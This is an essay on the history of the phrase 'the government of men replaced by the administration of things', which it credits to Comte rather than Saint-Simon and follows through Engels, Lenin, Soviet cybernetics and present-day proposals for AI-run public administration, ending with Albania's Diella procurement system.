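# "From the government of men to the administration of things": the Saint-Simonian ideal and rule by algorithm

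## Who wrote the phrase

In 1878 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote that "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things." He was predicting that commanding people, backed by force, would one day give way to managing goods, works and production. Many writers who quote the phrase credit it to an older Frenchman, Henri de Saint-Simon. People still quote it in arguments about technocracy, meaning rule by technical experts instead of elected politicians, and about whether computer systems should make public decisions.

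Claude Henri de Rouvroy, comte de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), was a nobleman who fought in the American war of independence and speculated in confiscated church land during the French Revolution. He began to write only at about forty, as Al-Matary (2013) notes in a review of the first complete edition of his works (2012). After Napoleon's fall he published several short-lived periodicals, funded largely by manufacturers, to promote the cause of the industrials (*industriels*), his word for everyone who does productive work, from labourers to bankers. From 1817 to 1824 his secretary was Auguste Comte (1798–1857), who later founded positivism, the doctrine that knowledge of society, like knowledge of nature, must rest on observation. The two worked so closely that scholars still disagree over who wrote what in the periodicals. They fell out in 1824, while the essay containing the earliest known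 version of the formula was being printed for the second time.

### People governed, things administered

The vocabulary is older than the collaboration. Ben Kafka's genealogy of the formula, *The Administration of Things*, begins with the Marquis de Chastellux, who discussed the meaning of the word "police" in *On Public Happiness* (1772). Chastellux wrote that in current French the word could mean "the government of men as distinct from administration", while administration meant "the government of property". He contrasts men with property rather than with things, and uses "government" for both.

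The two phrases that Engels would use were in print together by November 1789. In the first months of the Revolution, the newspaper *Moniteur universel* published a plan for the new municipality of Paris, which was to unite in one assembly several powers that the old regime had kept apart. Its author found this fitting, since a municipal constitution "essentially comprises the administration of things and the government of people". The article was unsigned, but Kafka attributes it to Jacques Peuchet, an administrator and early social scientist, who made the same distinction in another article the following spring and again in a volume of the *Encyclopédie méthodique* in 1792. Peuchet joined the two phrases with "and", treating both as a city's work and seeing no need to rank them.

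Louis de Bonald, a Catholic royalist, did see a conflict. He complained in *Primitive Legislation* (1802) that the modern state had perfected "the administration of things at the expense of the administration of men", looking after commerce, roads and accounts while neglecting religion and morals. In an 1810 essay he argued that governments that tried to regulate everything from one centre were overwhelmed by details, and that the administration of things had made them "lose sight of the direction of men". Bonald is the first writer in Kafka's series to describe one activity growing as the other shrinks, and he thought this a misfortune.

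It is less clear whether Comte took anything from these writers. Kafka holds that Comte built on distinctions circulating in late eighteenth-century books and tracts, but he bases this on similar wording and cites no passage in which Comte refers to Chastellux or Peuchet. Bonald is the most likely link, since the Catholic Encyclopedia's article on the Saint-Simonians lists his writings among the influences on both Saint-Simon and Comte.

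### Comte's sentence

Comte was 24 when he wrote the *Plan of the Scientific Work Necessary to Reorganise Society*, which he always regarded as his seminal work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*. Towards the end of an argument that a scientific politics would leave no room for arbitrariness (power that follows its holder's will rather than a known rule), he wrote, "The government of things replaces that of men." He added that only then is there really law in politics, in Montesquieu's sense of the word. Peuchet had set the two activities side by side and Bonald had mourned the loss of one of them, but Comte introduced the verb "replaces" and welcomed the change.

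The essay's printing history explains much of the later confusion. Comte recalled that it was printed in a hundred copies in May 1822 and in a larger run in April 1824. Both times it appeared in a publication of Saint-Simon's. The 1822 version formed the bulk of a pamphlet on the social contract for which Saint-Simon had written only the opening pages. In his introduction, which Bourdeau (2019) reprints in *Saint-Simon et Auguste Comte*, Saint-Simon attributed the essay to "one of my collaborators and friends", whom he did not name. In 1824 it became the third instalment of Saint-Simon's *Catéchisme des industriels* ("catechism of the industrials"), with a new title, *Système de politique positive*, and a separate title page bearing Comte's name. Saint-Simon now identified the author as "our pupil Auguste Comte".

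According to Kafka, Saint-Simon wanted the credit and Comte insisted on having his own name on the work. Bourdeau, who has gone through the documents of these two years, trusts Comte's version much less. Comte's is the only account of the break, and almost none of his letters survive from between September 1820 and April 1824. Comte maintained that Saint-Simon had obstructed the reprint for fear of being outshone. Bourdeau calls this false, and the evidence supports Bourdeau. Saint-Simon was desperate to have the essay and its promised sequel. His main backer, the manufacturer Ternaux, had made the completion of Comte's work a condition of further money, and in March 1823, soon after learning that it was not ready, Saint-Simon shot himself in the head and survived. Under a draft contract from later that year or early 1824, Comte would sell him the right to print the volume and reprint it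 indefinitely, for 2,400 francs in twelve instalments, but would remain its author.

Comte also misled later readers about who wrote the phrase. In a foreword to the 1824 printing, he called himself Saint-Simon's pupil, described their writings as a single body of doctrine, and asked that any approval of the work go to Saint-Simon as the founder of the school. Bourdeau advises reading this skeptically, given the state of relations between the two by then. But a reader who believed the foreword would have had good reason to attribute the sentence to Saint-Simon. So would anyone who read it in the 1875 edition of Saint-Simon's works, which includes the third instalment with the others.

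### How firm the attribution is

Kafka writes that the formula "was not actually Saint-Simon's, but Auguste Comte's". Kafka searched several online databases, including the collected works of Saint-Simon and of his disciple Prosper Enfantin, and found no earlier appearance. The attribution also relies on a footnote by Célestin Bouglé and Élie Halévy in their 1924 edition of the disciples' lectures. That footnote is slightly at odds with Kafka's remark that Comte's authorship seems to have escaped previous commentators.

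The search may have missed an earlier version of the phrase. The "complete works" that Kafka consulted appear, from the description, to be the 47-volume set of 1865–78, which is not complete. Jean Dautry, who edited Saint-Simon's *Textes choisis* in 1951, warned that the set's eleven volumes of Saint-Simon include some of his periodicals and pamphlets only in fragments and omit others entirely. Searching the 2012 edition would be a better test.

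Whether Comte wrote the 1822 sentence is a separate question, and the evidence that he did is about as strong as textual evidence gets. Bourdeau reports that nobody disputes Comte's authorship of the whole essay. Even the editors of the 2012 edition, who generally play down Comte's share in Saint-Simon's output, assign the text to him "without question".

### The nearest thing in Saint-Simon

Saint-Simon's own publications, however, come close to the idea more than once. In *L'Organisateur* (1819–20), two years or more before Comte's essay, he contrasted an old system in which men govern society with a new one in which only principles govern it. The Catholic Encyclopedia's article gives two further statements in English, which it credits to Saint-Simon and Comte together. The first is that there should be "no more governors to command", but instead "administrators to exercise a directing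 function". The second is that a "governmental, or military" regime should give way to an "administrative or industrial" one. Saint-Simon develops this second contrast, between a *régime gouvernemental* and a *régime administratif*, in the *Catéchisme*.

The *Catéchisme* probably does not echo Comte, although it began to appear only in December 1823. Bourdeau's survey lists the transition from a system of government to a system of administration among the themes that already took up a considerable part of Saint-Simon's writing by the spring of 1822, just before the *Plan* came out.

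None of these statements contains the word "things". Saint-Simon contrasts one kind of regime with another, or governors with administrators, whereas Comte contrasts men with things. The dates don't settle which of them had the idea first, because Comte had worked closely with Saint-Simon since 1817. Mary Pickering, Comte's biographer, has argued that he wrote a number of the texts, or parts of texts, that Saint-Simon published under his own name; the 2012 editors passed over her conclusions. Scholars agree that the two men wrote *Du système industriel*, the periodical of 1820–22, together, and Bourdeau finds that many passages in it read like the *Plan*. He leaves open whether Comte in 1822 was reclaiming his own idea or appropriating Saint-Simon's, and suggests that statistical studies of style, like those used to identify spurious dialogues among Plato's works, might help.

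After Saint-Simon's death, his disciples set out his teaching in public lectures, the *Exposition* of 1829. They knew Comte's essay well. In a digression on it in the fifteenth lecture, they say that it had introduced several of them to Saint-Simon's doctrine. One of the circle, Gustave d'Eichthal, had given it to John Stuart Mill in 1828. Yet no version of the formula has been found in the *Exposition* itself. Kafka knows of no appearance besides Comte's, and cites in support a footnote by Bouglé and Halévy from their annotations to the *Exposition*. In the lecturers' best-known contrast, which has a similar structure but different terms, the exploitation of man by man gives way to the exploitation of nature by men in association.

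### Engels's two passages

Engels took up the idea twice in *Anti-Dühring* (1878), a polemic against the Berlin lecturer Eugen Dühring, and included both passages in the excerpt he published in 1880 as *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific*. That pamphlet became one of the most widely translated texts of the socialist movement, which is the main reason people remember his wording.

The first passage belongs to a short history of the utopian socialists. Engels writes that in 1816 Saint-Simon declared politics to be the science of production, and that this already plainly shows the idea of converting "political rule over men into an administration of things". Engels credits Saint-Simon with the idea but does not claim to be quoting him. The date he gives is a year before Comte became Saint-Simon's secretary, so he was not simply putting the wrong name to the sentence of 1822. Engels leaves Comte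 out of this history, and Kafka suspects that he was following Marx, who had dismissed Comte's work in a letter with a single obscenity.

In the second passage Engels speaks for himself. Once society as a whole owns the means of production, the state has no class left to hold down and dies out, and at that point the government of persons gives way to the administration of things and "the conduct of processes of production". Set against Comte's sentence, almost every term has moved:

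| | Comte, 1822 | Engels, 1878 |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | the government of men | the government of persons |
| What takes its place | the government of things | the administration of things and the conduct of production |
| The part of "things" | they govern, in the sense in which Montesquieu wrote that climate or customs govern men | people manage them |
| What the change brings | real law in politics | the end of the state |
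| Whom the writer credits | Montesquieu, for the meaning of "law" | Saint-Simon, for the idea |

The third row follows Kafka's reading, in which the important change is from "government" to "administration". "The government of things" can mean that things do the governing. "The administration of things" hardly allows that reading, because it implies that somebody administers them. Kafka thinks that Engels either missed Comte's meaning or ignored it. Engels may also never have had Comte's sentence in mind. "Administration" was Saint-Simon's word for what comes after government, and Engels could have arrived at his version from there, without the *Plan*. Kafka does not trace how the wording reached him.

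In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin quoted Saint-Simon's "famous phrase" as "replacing the government of persons by the administration of things". Kafka presents Comte's sentence as the first and only appearance of that phrase, but Comte wrote neither "persons" nor "administration". Both words are in Engels, whose version is the earliest in Kafka's series in which the administration of things replaces government rather than accompanying or competing with it. Stalin was therefore right to call it "Engels's formula" in 1939.

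## What Saint-Simon and Comte meant by it

Historians have read the formula as a promise of rule by experts, rule by law, an end to revolution, or less government, and there are texts to support each reading. The best check on these readings is the institutions that Saint-Simon and his school designed, because designing a parliament requires specifying who makes the decisions.

Saint-Simon published his most detailed design in *L'Organisateur*, a periodical of 1819–20, which opened with a parable. He asked readers to imagine that France suddenly lost its three thousand leading scientists, artists and artisans, counting bankers and farmers among the artisans. The nation, he wrote, would become "a body without a soul" and need at least a generation to recover. He then imagined it losing thirty thousand of the people reputed most important in the state, from the king's brother to the ten thousand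 richest idle landowners. In his view, the French would be sorry, because they were kind, but the state would suffer no political harm. One of the princes on this second list, the duc de Berry, was murdered in February 1820, and the authorities unsuccessfully prosecuted Saint-Simon as a moral accomplice.

The second list also includes every prefect and every ministry employee. So the administrators Saint-Simon wanted in place of governors were people who had run farms, workshops and banks, not civil servants. In the *Catéchisme* he argues that the leading industrials had proved their capacity for "positive administration" by succeeding in private business.

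### Three chambers and a canal

The plan that follows the parable puts public works under a new parliament. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1952), in *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, summarises its three chambers:

| Chamber | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 200 engineers and 100 artists (poets, writers, painters, sculptors, architects, musicians) | Draws up plans for public works |
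| Examination | 100 biologists, 100 physicists, 100 mathematicians | Scrutinises and approves the plans |
| Execution | The richest and most successful entrepreneurs | Watches over the work |

A canal proposal would presumably go through the chambers in that order. The engineers in the first chamber would propose a route, and the artists would plan what stood along it. In a note to the plan, Saint-Simon wanted to set aside some 50,000 *arpents* of land (about 20,000 hectares, by his editor Dautry's reckoning) at the most picturesque points on roads and canals, as resting places for travellers and pleasure gardens for local people. Each garden would have a museum of local products, lodgings for artists, and musicians to stir whatever passions the national good required. The scientists in the second chamber would check the proposal, perhaps asking whether there was enough water to fill the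 locks, and the entrepreneurs would oversee the digging. In a pamphlet of January 1822, Saint-Simon added that the state should readily grant such works to private builders as full concessions and not haggle over their profits.

No one votes at any stage on whether the country wants canals. Saint-Simon's reason, in a passage that Hayek quotes at length, is that a society organised to increase its prosperity has only practical questions left: which enterprises would increase it most, given current scientific and industrial knowledge, and how to carry them out at the least cost and in the least time. He calls such questions "eminently positive and soluble". He says the answers must come from scientific demonstrations "totally independent of human will", which anyone educated enough to follow them may discuss. Government by command would shrink to "nil or practically nil".

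Land ownership makes it hard to separate administering things from governing men. One of the new parliament's first tasks was to rewrite property law on the basis "most favorable to production". An owner who refused to let the canal cross his land would have to argue his case under that law. Saint-Simon counted this as administration, though the owner might well have considered it government.

### The disciples' bank

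After Saint-Simon's death his disciples went further. In their lectures of 1829–30 they adopted the economist Sismondi's account of commercial crises. On this account, isolated owners decide who may use land and capital, but none of them can see the whole economy, so production is "deficient at one point and excessive at another". Hayek reports that their remedy began with the state, which was to become an association of workers, inheriting in place of families so that land and capital passed out of private hands.

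A system of banks would then distribute them. Its branches would learn what each district and industry needed. A central bank would hold all productive wealth, compare these needs across the economy, and entrust tools and funds to the industrialists it judged most capable. Anyone who wanted to build a canal would have to apply to the bank, which would weigh the project against every other use of the same resources.

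The central bank has a precedent in Saint-Simon's *Catéchisme*, where he wanted the great Paris banking houses to coordinate industry because bankers know how its branches depend on one another. But those houses were private firms, and his canal builders kept their profits. The disciples wanted to abolish private capital, and said that the central bank "constitutes the government in the material sphere". Dautry, Saint-Simon's editor, doubts that they understood him, and points out that only one of them had ever met him. The bank is therefore good evidence of the school's aims but much weaker evidence of Saint-Simon's.

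### Rule by experts

The best-known reading connects the formula with technocracy. The sociologist Daniel Bell, whom Kafka quotes, wrote in 1973 that the administration of things, or "the substitution of rational judgment for politics", was technocracy's hallmark. His definition doesn't establish what Saint-Simon intended. Hayek makes the historical case for the connection, as does Martínez Mesa (2021), who argues in *Saint-Simon y los orígenes del pensamiento tecnocrático* that modern technocratic thought begins with Saint-Simon.

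Hayek's strongest evidence is Saint-Simon's passage on soluble questions. Saint-Simon knew it was new to treat social organisation "exactly in the same manner as one treats other scientific questions". Hayek thinks this carries engineering methods far beyond the field where they work. He also quotes *Du système industriel* (1821), where Saint-Simon complains that the "vague and metaphysical idea of liberty" impedes "the action of the masses on the individual". Hayek opposed central planning and chose his quotations accordingly, but these are hard to read as liberal.

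According to Martínez Mesa, Saint-Simon proposed a public subscription at Isaac Newton's tomb in 1803 to support an elected council of 21 scientists and artists, who would accept no office or money from governments. Saint-Simon later included entrepreneurs in the scheme. Martínez Mesa argues that Saint-Simon kept changing who would rule because he repeatedly failed to find backers, but he always gave science the authority. Martínez Mesa concludes that Saint-Simon wanted to give power to science more than to scientists, whose task was to see that its laws were applied.

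The third chamber fits this reading least well, because its members qualify by being rich. The banker Jacques Laffitte, an early backer, objected that success in business did not prove that someone had abilities useful to society. Saint-Simon's reply, as Dautry reports it, assumed the point Laffitte was questioning. He said that even if some industrials were unfit to direct public affairs, anyone who was fit would be found among them.

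### Government by the nature of things

Kafka's interpretation concerns only Comte and depends on Comte's appeal to Montesquieu in the sentence after the formula. Montesquieu had defined laws as "necessary relations deriving from the nature of things", and had written that "many things govern men", among them climate, religion, past examples and manners. Kafka infers that Comte's "things" include circumstances, events and customs as well as objects. They govern by limiting what people can or may do. For example, rainfall and terrain limit where a canal can run, whatever a minister orders. Comte thought that a society's stage of civilisation limits its choice of institutions just as firmly. Engels used "things" in a much more ordinary sense, for what people manage.

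On this view, Comte was attacking arbitrary power, which he found in democracies as well as monarchies. If society as a whole replaced the legislator, he wrote, it would exercise arbitrary power over itself, and the disadvantages would be "greater than ever". He thought only a scientific politics could remove the danger, because it would prescribe "as unequivocally as possible" what could be done in each era.

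This account of the sentence is convincing, because Comte himself refers to Montesquieu. Kafka also says that the formula gives little cause for worry, but the rest of the essay counts against this. Hayek points to Comte's argument that there is no liberty of conscience in astronomy or physics, and that there will be none in politics once politics is a science. Also, if laws are discovered and not made, no assembly can repeal them, and somebody still has to announce what they require, a job Comte gave to scientists.

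Saint-Simon also wanted to abolish arbitrariness, but his approach varied. In *L'Organisateur*, he argued that a clear goal leaves no room for the arbitrariness "of men or even of laws". In the pamphlet of January 1822, he had the nation write its wishes into the first article of a social contract, so that arbitrary powers would lapse because the nation had set the government's course. A few months later, Comte wanted science to set that course.

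### An end to the Revolution

In a 1989 essay, which Kafka summarises, the historian Keith Baker argues that Saint-Simon and Comte mainly wanted to end the era of the French Revolution. Scientists would discover the laws by which societies develop, and industrialists would rebuild institutions to match. Baker calls their idea of knowledge "theocratic" because it made any departure from reason a kind of heresy.

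Plenty of evidence supports the first part. *Du système industriel* is mainly about how to end the Revolution, and Saint-Simon warns there that it will never end while lawyers and "metaphysicians" run public affairs. Comte's essay describes a vicious circle of revolutions that kings and peoples can escape only by adopting the same doctrine.

The charge of heresy-hunting fits Comte better than the Saint-Simon of 1820. Comte wrote that only a madman would knowingly rebel against how things are, which makes every opponent either ignorant or mad. Saint-Simon left the demonstrations open to discussion, though only among the educated. But he had proposed a cult of Newton in 1803, and in his last book, *Nouveau christianisme* (1825), he turned his system into a religion. In Martínez Mesa's view, this steadily made science sacred and put the authority of scientists and technicians beyond challenge.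 Within a few years, the disciples had founded a church with two "Supreme Fathers".

### As little government as possible

Saint-Simon can also be read as an advocate of small government and free association among producers. In an 1817 essay, which Hayek also cites, he wanted a political power that only ensured that "the workers are not disturbed", so that they could exchange their products in complete freedom. Dautry credits him with helping to popularise the idea of cheap government. In the *Catéchisme*, Saint-Simon complained that the French had paid 500 million francs a year in taxes before the Revolution and now paid a billion. He proposed that the leading industrials draw up the budget, because they had the strongest interest in keeping spending down.

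Dautry's edition could also mislead anyone looking for the formula. An extract from the January 1822 pamphlet appears under a line, written by the editor in 1951, recommending that society "administer things" (*administrer les choses*). In the extract itself, Saint-Simon promises that France will be governed as little and as cheaply as possible.

Hayek attributes the 1817 essay partly to the liberal group for whom Saint-Simon was then writing. That explanation is incomplete, since Saint-Simon still wanted minimal government in 1822 and 1823, after most of his liberal backers had left him. The better objection is that he never thought producers could manage without direction. His secretary before Comte, the future historian Augustin Thierry, left him over this. In their final quarrel Saint-Simon reportedly said, "I cannot conceive of association without government of someone", and Thierry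 answered that he could not conceive of it without liberty. Martínez Mesa notes that Saint-Simon later proposed a temporary dictatorship. *Industrie et régénération sociale* (2016), a study of the engineers among the disciples, similarly says that the industrials' energy would bring peace and prosperity, provided that it was suitably organised.

### How much of the 1822 essay is Saint-Simon's

Although Comte wrote the essay, historians disagree about how many of its ideas were his own. Frank Manuel, in his 1963 book on Saint-Simon, stresses Comte's debt to his employer, while Mary Pickering, in a 1993 article, stresses what Comte added. Kafka cites both in a note without choosing between them.

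Hayek appears to side with Manuel when he calls the essay "little more than a brilliant restatement of Saint-Simon's doctrine". But he also reports that Comte wrote the eighth and ninth letters in *L'Organisateur* and later republished them under his own name. Hayek finds in those letters the first suggestion that society will need only "administration" and no longer "government". If Hayek is right, part of the doctrine that Comte restated in 1822 was Comte's own.

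Even careful editors have confused Saint-Simon's writing with Comte's. Dautry credits Saint-Simon with a remark in *L'Organisateur* about the rise of a class of engineers, but Hayek attributes it to Comte. Dautry also credits Saint-Simon with the claim, two pages later in the same volume, that the French people no longer need "to be governed, that is to say, commanded". That sentence is probably Comte's too.

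The evidence therefore supports a position between Manuel's and Pickering's. The preference for administration over government was already a shared idea by 1820, and Comte may have been the first to put it in those words. The law of three stages reached its final form in the 1822 essay. It holds that every branch of knowledge passes from a theological through a metaphysical to a scientific state. As far as anyone has found, the contrast between men and things also reached its final form in that essay.

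### Which readings fit together

Comte's essay combines rule by experts and government by the nature of things in one argument about how to end the Revolution. He expected a science of politics to end it, and he described the result as the government of things. Hayek and Kafka can both be right about what he meant, but they disagree about whether it threatened freedom, and the passage about conscience favours Hayek on that point.

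Saint-Simon asks for both expert rule and minimal government in one sentence of the *Catéchisme*. Most people, he writes, want to be governed as cheaply and as little as possible, and by the most capable men. The two demands can be reconciled if governing means commanding, the definition given in *L'Organisateur*. He could want very few soldiers, courtiers and lawyers, and still want a single body to plan the nation's public works.

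The texts do not support a stronger version of the minimal-government reading, in which producers would be free to choose their own ends. In the plan of 1820 the body politic sets society's direction, but Saint-Simon has already decided that this will be greater prosperity, and none of the three chambers has the job of asking whether people would prefer something else. The disciples' bank rules out even the weaker version, because its directors would decide who received land, tools and capital.

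## The case for replacing politics with administration, from Engels to AI

Saint-Simon's disciples left administration to the directors of a central bank. Half a century later Engels also wanted society to own all productive wealth, but he did not say who would manage it. He tried to show that under common ownership nobody would need to rule.

### Why the state would die out

Kafka's *The Administration of Things* quotes the argument from *Anti-Dühring* at length. It has five steps:

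1. A ruling class builds up a state to protect the conditions under which it profits. Above all, the state uses force to keep an exploited class (slaves, serfs or wage labourers) in its place.
2. A revolution makes the state the representative of the whole of society, and the state takes possession of the means of production in society's name. Engels calls this its "last independent act as a State".
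3. Without private owners there are no classes. The "anarchy in production" ends too, and with it the struggle for existence that sets individuals against one another.
4. Nothing is left to repress, so a special force for repression has no function. State interference becomes superfluous "in one domain after another" and stops of its own accord.
5. People still have to produce and distribute goods. That remaining work is the administration of things.

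Engels's argument depends mostly on the third step. If ownership divides people into classes, common ownership ends classes almost by definition. But Engels also assumes that people clash mainly because the market sets them against each other. Otherwise, courts and police would still be needed once there were no capitalists.

Engels was arguing against reformists, who hoped to turn the existing state to better purposes, and anarchists, who wanted to abolish it outright. He thought the reformists' aim was impossible and that the anarchists had mistaken a symptom, the state, for the cause, capitalism. Under his own prediction, a good deal of authority would remain. The Marxist historian Isaac Deutscher, defending that prediction to students in London in 1960, said a policeman can use his baton to direct traffic or to break up a demonstration of strikers, and he wanted to end only the second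 use. He believed the image came from Trotsky.

Comte had relied on scientists, but Engels expected the workers to take charge. Kafka reads this as close to an attack on expertise, while noting that Engels never says workers would know how to run an economy. Engels said so little because he thought the earlier socialists' compulsion to settle every detail of the future made them utopian. But this omission left a gap in his argument, because those who know how to run the railways and share out the coal could become a new ruling group, whether or not they own anything.

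### Everyone takes a turn

Lenin tried to fill the gap in *The State and Revolution* (1917), which he wrote shortly before the Bolsheviks took power. Much of it is a commentary on Engels, directed at rival socialists who took "dies out" as a reason to wait. Lenin insisted that, for Engels, a violent revolution had to come first. He wanted workers to elect officials, pay them a workman's wage and recall them at will. He thought capitalism had already reduced most of the officials' work to checking and recording, which anyone who could read and do sums could manage. Everybody could then take a turn as a bureaucrat, so that nobody would become one for good. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, a critic of the idea, later cited him as saying that even a cook could take charge of such an administration.

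Nikolai Bukharin and Yevgeni Preobrazhensky gave much the same answer three years later, after some experience of power. In their *ABC of Communism* (1920) they admitted that opening administration to the whole working population had not always gone well, and that even the "best of comrades" had much to learn. They expected people to learn by rotating continuously through different functions. Once every healthy adult had taken part, they expected the last traces of bureaucracy to vanish and society to begin the administration of things, by which they meant "machinery, buildings, locomotives, and other apparatus".

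Engels thought that taking over the means of production was enough to start the state's disappearance. By 1920 the Soviet state had taken over large-scale industry and still had its bureaucrats, so Bukharin and Preobrazhensky added universal participation as a further condition. Their remedy partly undermines itself, because rotation moves people on just as they are becoming competent.

Neither man survived Stalin, who discussed the prediction in a report to the party congress in March 1939. He said that Engels was right, but only on the assumption of a world revolution. Engels, he argued, had never considered a country where socialism had won alone. Such a country faced attack from its capitalist neighbours, and therefore needed a state with a trained army, "well-organized punitive organs" and a strong intelligence service. Kafka says that Stalin condemned the formula, but in the passages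 Kafka quotes, Stalin seems instead to postpone it indefinitely. The threat of invasion is a reason to keep an army, but it is a reason to keep the punitive organs only if the people they punish are working for the enemy, as the prosecutors had said of Bukharin in 1938.

### Machines as administrators

Rotation assumed that administration was simple, but planning a whole economy was not. In the 1950s cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, raised the hope that computers could do it. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, recounts how Soviet ideologues first rejected cybernetics as a reactionary American import and then, by the 1960s, made it the official ideology of economic planning. The state planning agency, Gosplan, set up an organisation to computerise the information passing between enterprises and government. But some of the cybernetics institutes never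 got a computer, gathering the data for a single plan took years, and the figures that enterprises reported were widely known to be useless. In Chile, under Salvador Allende's government of 1970–73, Project Cybersyn built a computer hub to coordinate the economy, with advice from the British cybernetician Stafford Beer. Beer hoped to replace bureaucratic inertia with instant decisions made without hierarchy, but the coup of 1973 cut the experiment short. Better hardware has since solved the Soviet shortage of computers, but managers still have a motive to misreport when a plan judges them by their own figures.

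### Automation as withering away

Present-day versions of the case rely on AI, whereas Lenin relied on citizens taking turns at administration. Of the present-day writers discussed here, only the sociologist James Hughes uses the formula, quoting Engels's passage at the head of a section on automating the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues a similar case without mentioning the formula, Engels or Saint-Simon. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, does not use the formula in the two statements his critics quote.

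Hughes starts from the idea that a bureaucracy is already an algorithm, a set of rules for turning cases into decisions, and that automating it simply removes the bureaucrats and the paper. He thinks the state is visibly withering as a result. By his figures, the US federal government, excluding the military, employed 4.3 per cent of Americans in the 1960s and 2 per cent by the time he wrote. Public employees at all levels fell from 10 per cent of the population in 2000 to 9 per cent, a thirty-year low. He also cites a Deloitte estimate that automation could soon cut up to another third of public-sector hours and jobs.

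These numbers support Hughes's argument less than he wants them to. He names the spending cuts after 2008 as another cause of the decline. More importantly, Engels's state dies when it stops repressing people, and a state can cut staff and go on repressing them. Several of Hughes's own examples of automation come from policing, surveillance and the pursuit of tax cheats, which are still the government of persons even if fewer officials carry it out.

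Hughes is more persuasive when he argues that large-scale planning is feasible. Walmart uses computers to forecast demand, reorder stock and route lorries for more than 11,000 shops in 27 countries, and he reckons that its internal economy is bigger than those of 157 countries. This is a fair reply to the objection that planners would have too much information to handle. But Walmart plans with the help of prices set in outside markets, and it doesn't have to decide what its customers ought to want.

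### Officials without human limits

Bullock and colleagues build their case on the weaknesses of human officials. They draw on the political scientist Herbert Simon, who argued that officials can compare only a few options, with limited memory, accuracy and time. They also draw on Max Weber, the sociologist of bureaucracy, for four pressures on any modern office: to work faster, stay impartial, act predictably and apply ever more complex law. They think AGI could relieve all of them. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

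They sketch two designs. In one, an agency becomes a single system that copies itself to handle many cases at once and shares information among the copies. In the other, the offices of an ordinary bureaucracy remain, but AI agents fill them. Agents would divide up the work of a policy analyst, who now gathers evidence and interprets legislation. One would review the regulations, another would check case law and a third would contact outside parties, and a human administrator would then approve or reject the result. They expect such agents to treat similar cases alike, much as Comte hoped to end arbitrariness, though they do not draw on him.

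Their most convincing example concerns tax audits. The US tax authority audits a high proportion of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. One reason is that its rule-based software can process these simple returns, and Black single mothers are among those harmed. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and examine the complicated returns of the rich. This would make tax administration both better and fairer without requiring any voter to give something up.

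The general claim is weaker because their definition of AGI already contains much of the conclusion. They write that AGI "by definition" may well outperform human officials on scale, cost and quality, so good governance "would essentially demand" widespread automation. But quality here means doing a given task well, and somebody still has to choose the tasks.

### Who gives the orders

Hughes wants voters to choose them. He is the only writer in this group who quotes Engels, but he wants to keep politics, and he calls decisions about public policy and resources "inescapably political". He is scathing about proposals for an AI sovereign that would work out what humanity really wants, and compares one of these, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, to the Communist Party's claim to know the workers' true interests. Hughes prefers machinery with no will of its own, supervised by citizens who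 have software for monitoring governments and companies, debating and voting. In Helsinki, for example, the city council publishes its decisions in a machine-readable form, and an app alerts residents to the ones that matter to them. He expects that citizens will eventually need devices that enhance their minds in order to keep up.

Bullock and colleagues likewise start with voters setting the government's goals, but they are more willing to automate the voting. They discuss "digital twins", simulations of individual citizens that could state preferences for people who lack the time or knowledge to do it themselves. An AGI could draft and rank the proposals, and elected representatives might end up mainly overseeing the system. Bullock and colleagues ask whether citizens who delegated this much would be giving up their chance to take part in a common undertaking.

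They also acknowledge the dangers to liberty. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, they place free societies in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to protect people and one too strong for them to resist. AGI could push a society out on either side. If private groups adopt it faster than governments do, the state may lose its authority. If the state gains most, cheap monitoring could let it punish every minor offence that officials now overlook. As a small early example, they cite the self-driving software that Tesla had to recall in 2022 because it rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. They warn that very few people will end up making the decisions unless somebody deliberately designs ways to spread control, and they call that outcome incompatible with the institutions of a free society.

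Ball has described something like this concentration of control as near. He was a senior policy adviser at the White House and the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, as the political scientist Yascha Mounk notes in introducing an interview with him. In a post from March 2025, shortly before he took that job, Ball wrote that a chief executive's command now loses some fidelity at each layer of management. Soon, he predicted, managers would say "jump" and up to millions of agents would answer "how high?" He added that the technology was arriving just as Donald Trump's party was promoting the theory of a "unitary executive", in which the president exercises the powers of the office absolutely. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) quote the post in *AI as Social Technology* to dispute it, but allow that Ball's politics are more complex than it suggests. They also cite a May 2026 *New York Magazine*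 report from a conference at Yale, where Ball reportedly said that AI might replace the Supreme Court and then the United States government: "It's going to be AI as governments."

Both statements are forecasts rather than recommendations, and the first is nearly the reverse of Engels's. In it, commands continue and are carried out more reliably, because software replaces the officials who might have objected or delayed. Citizens are still persons under government. The second forecast goes further, with software also replacing the people who give the orders.

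### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement, with the stated aim of ending corruption in the state's buying of goods, works and services. The idea is attractive because a program has no relatives to favour and gains nothing from a bribe.

Fourteen months later the government was still preparing Diella for the job. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on building the new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. Under the plan, Diella will give each company a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders will no longer have to collect certificates from separate offices. Diella will also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and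 the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, humans will still make the decisions, so Diella will not decide who wins a contract.

The timetable is unclear. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* of September 2026. A month later, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quoted her as saying that its use would start "within autumn". Rama's speech fits the 2027 date better.

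There is therefore no record yet to show whether the new system reduces corruption. Rama did give figures for procurement as a whole. Contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the latest full year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania improved its procurement before the new system existed.

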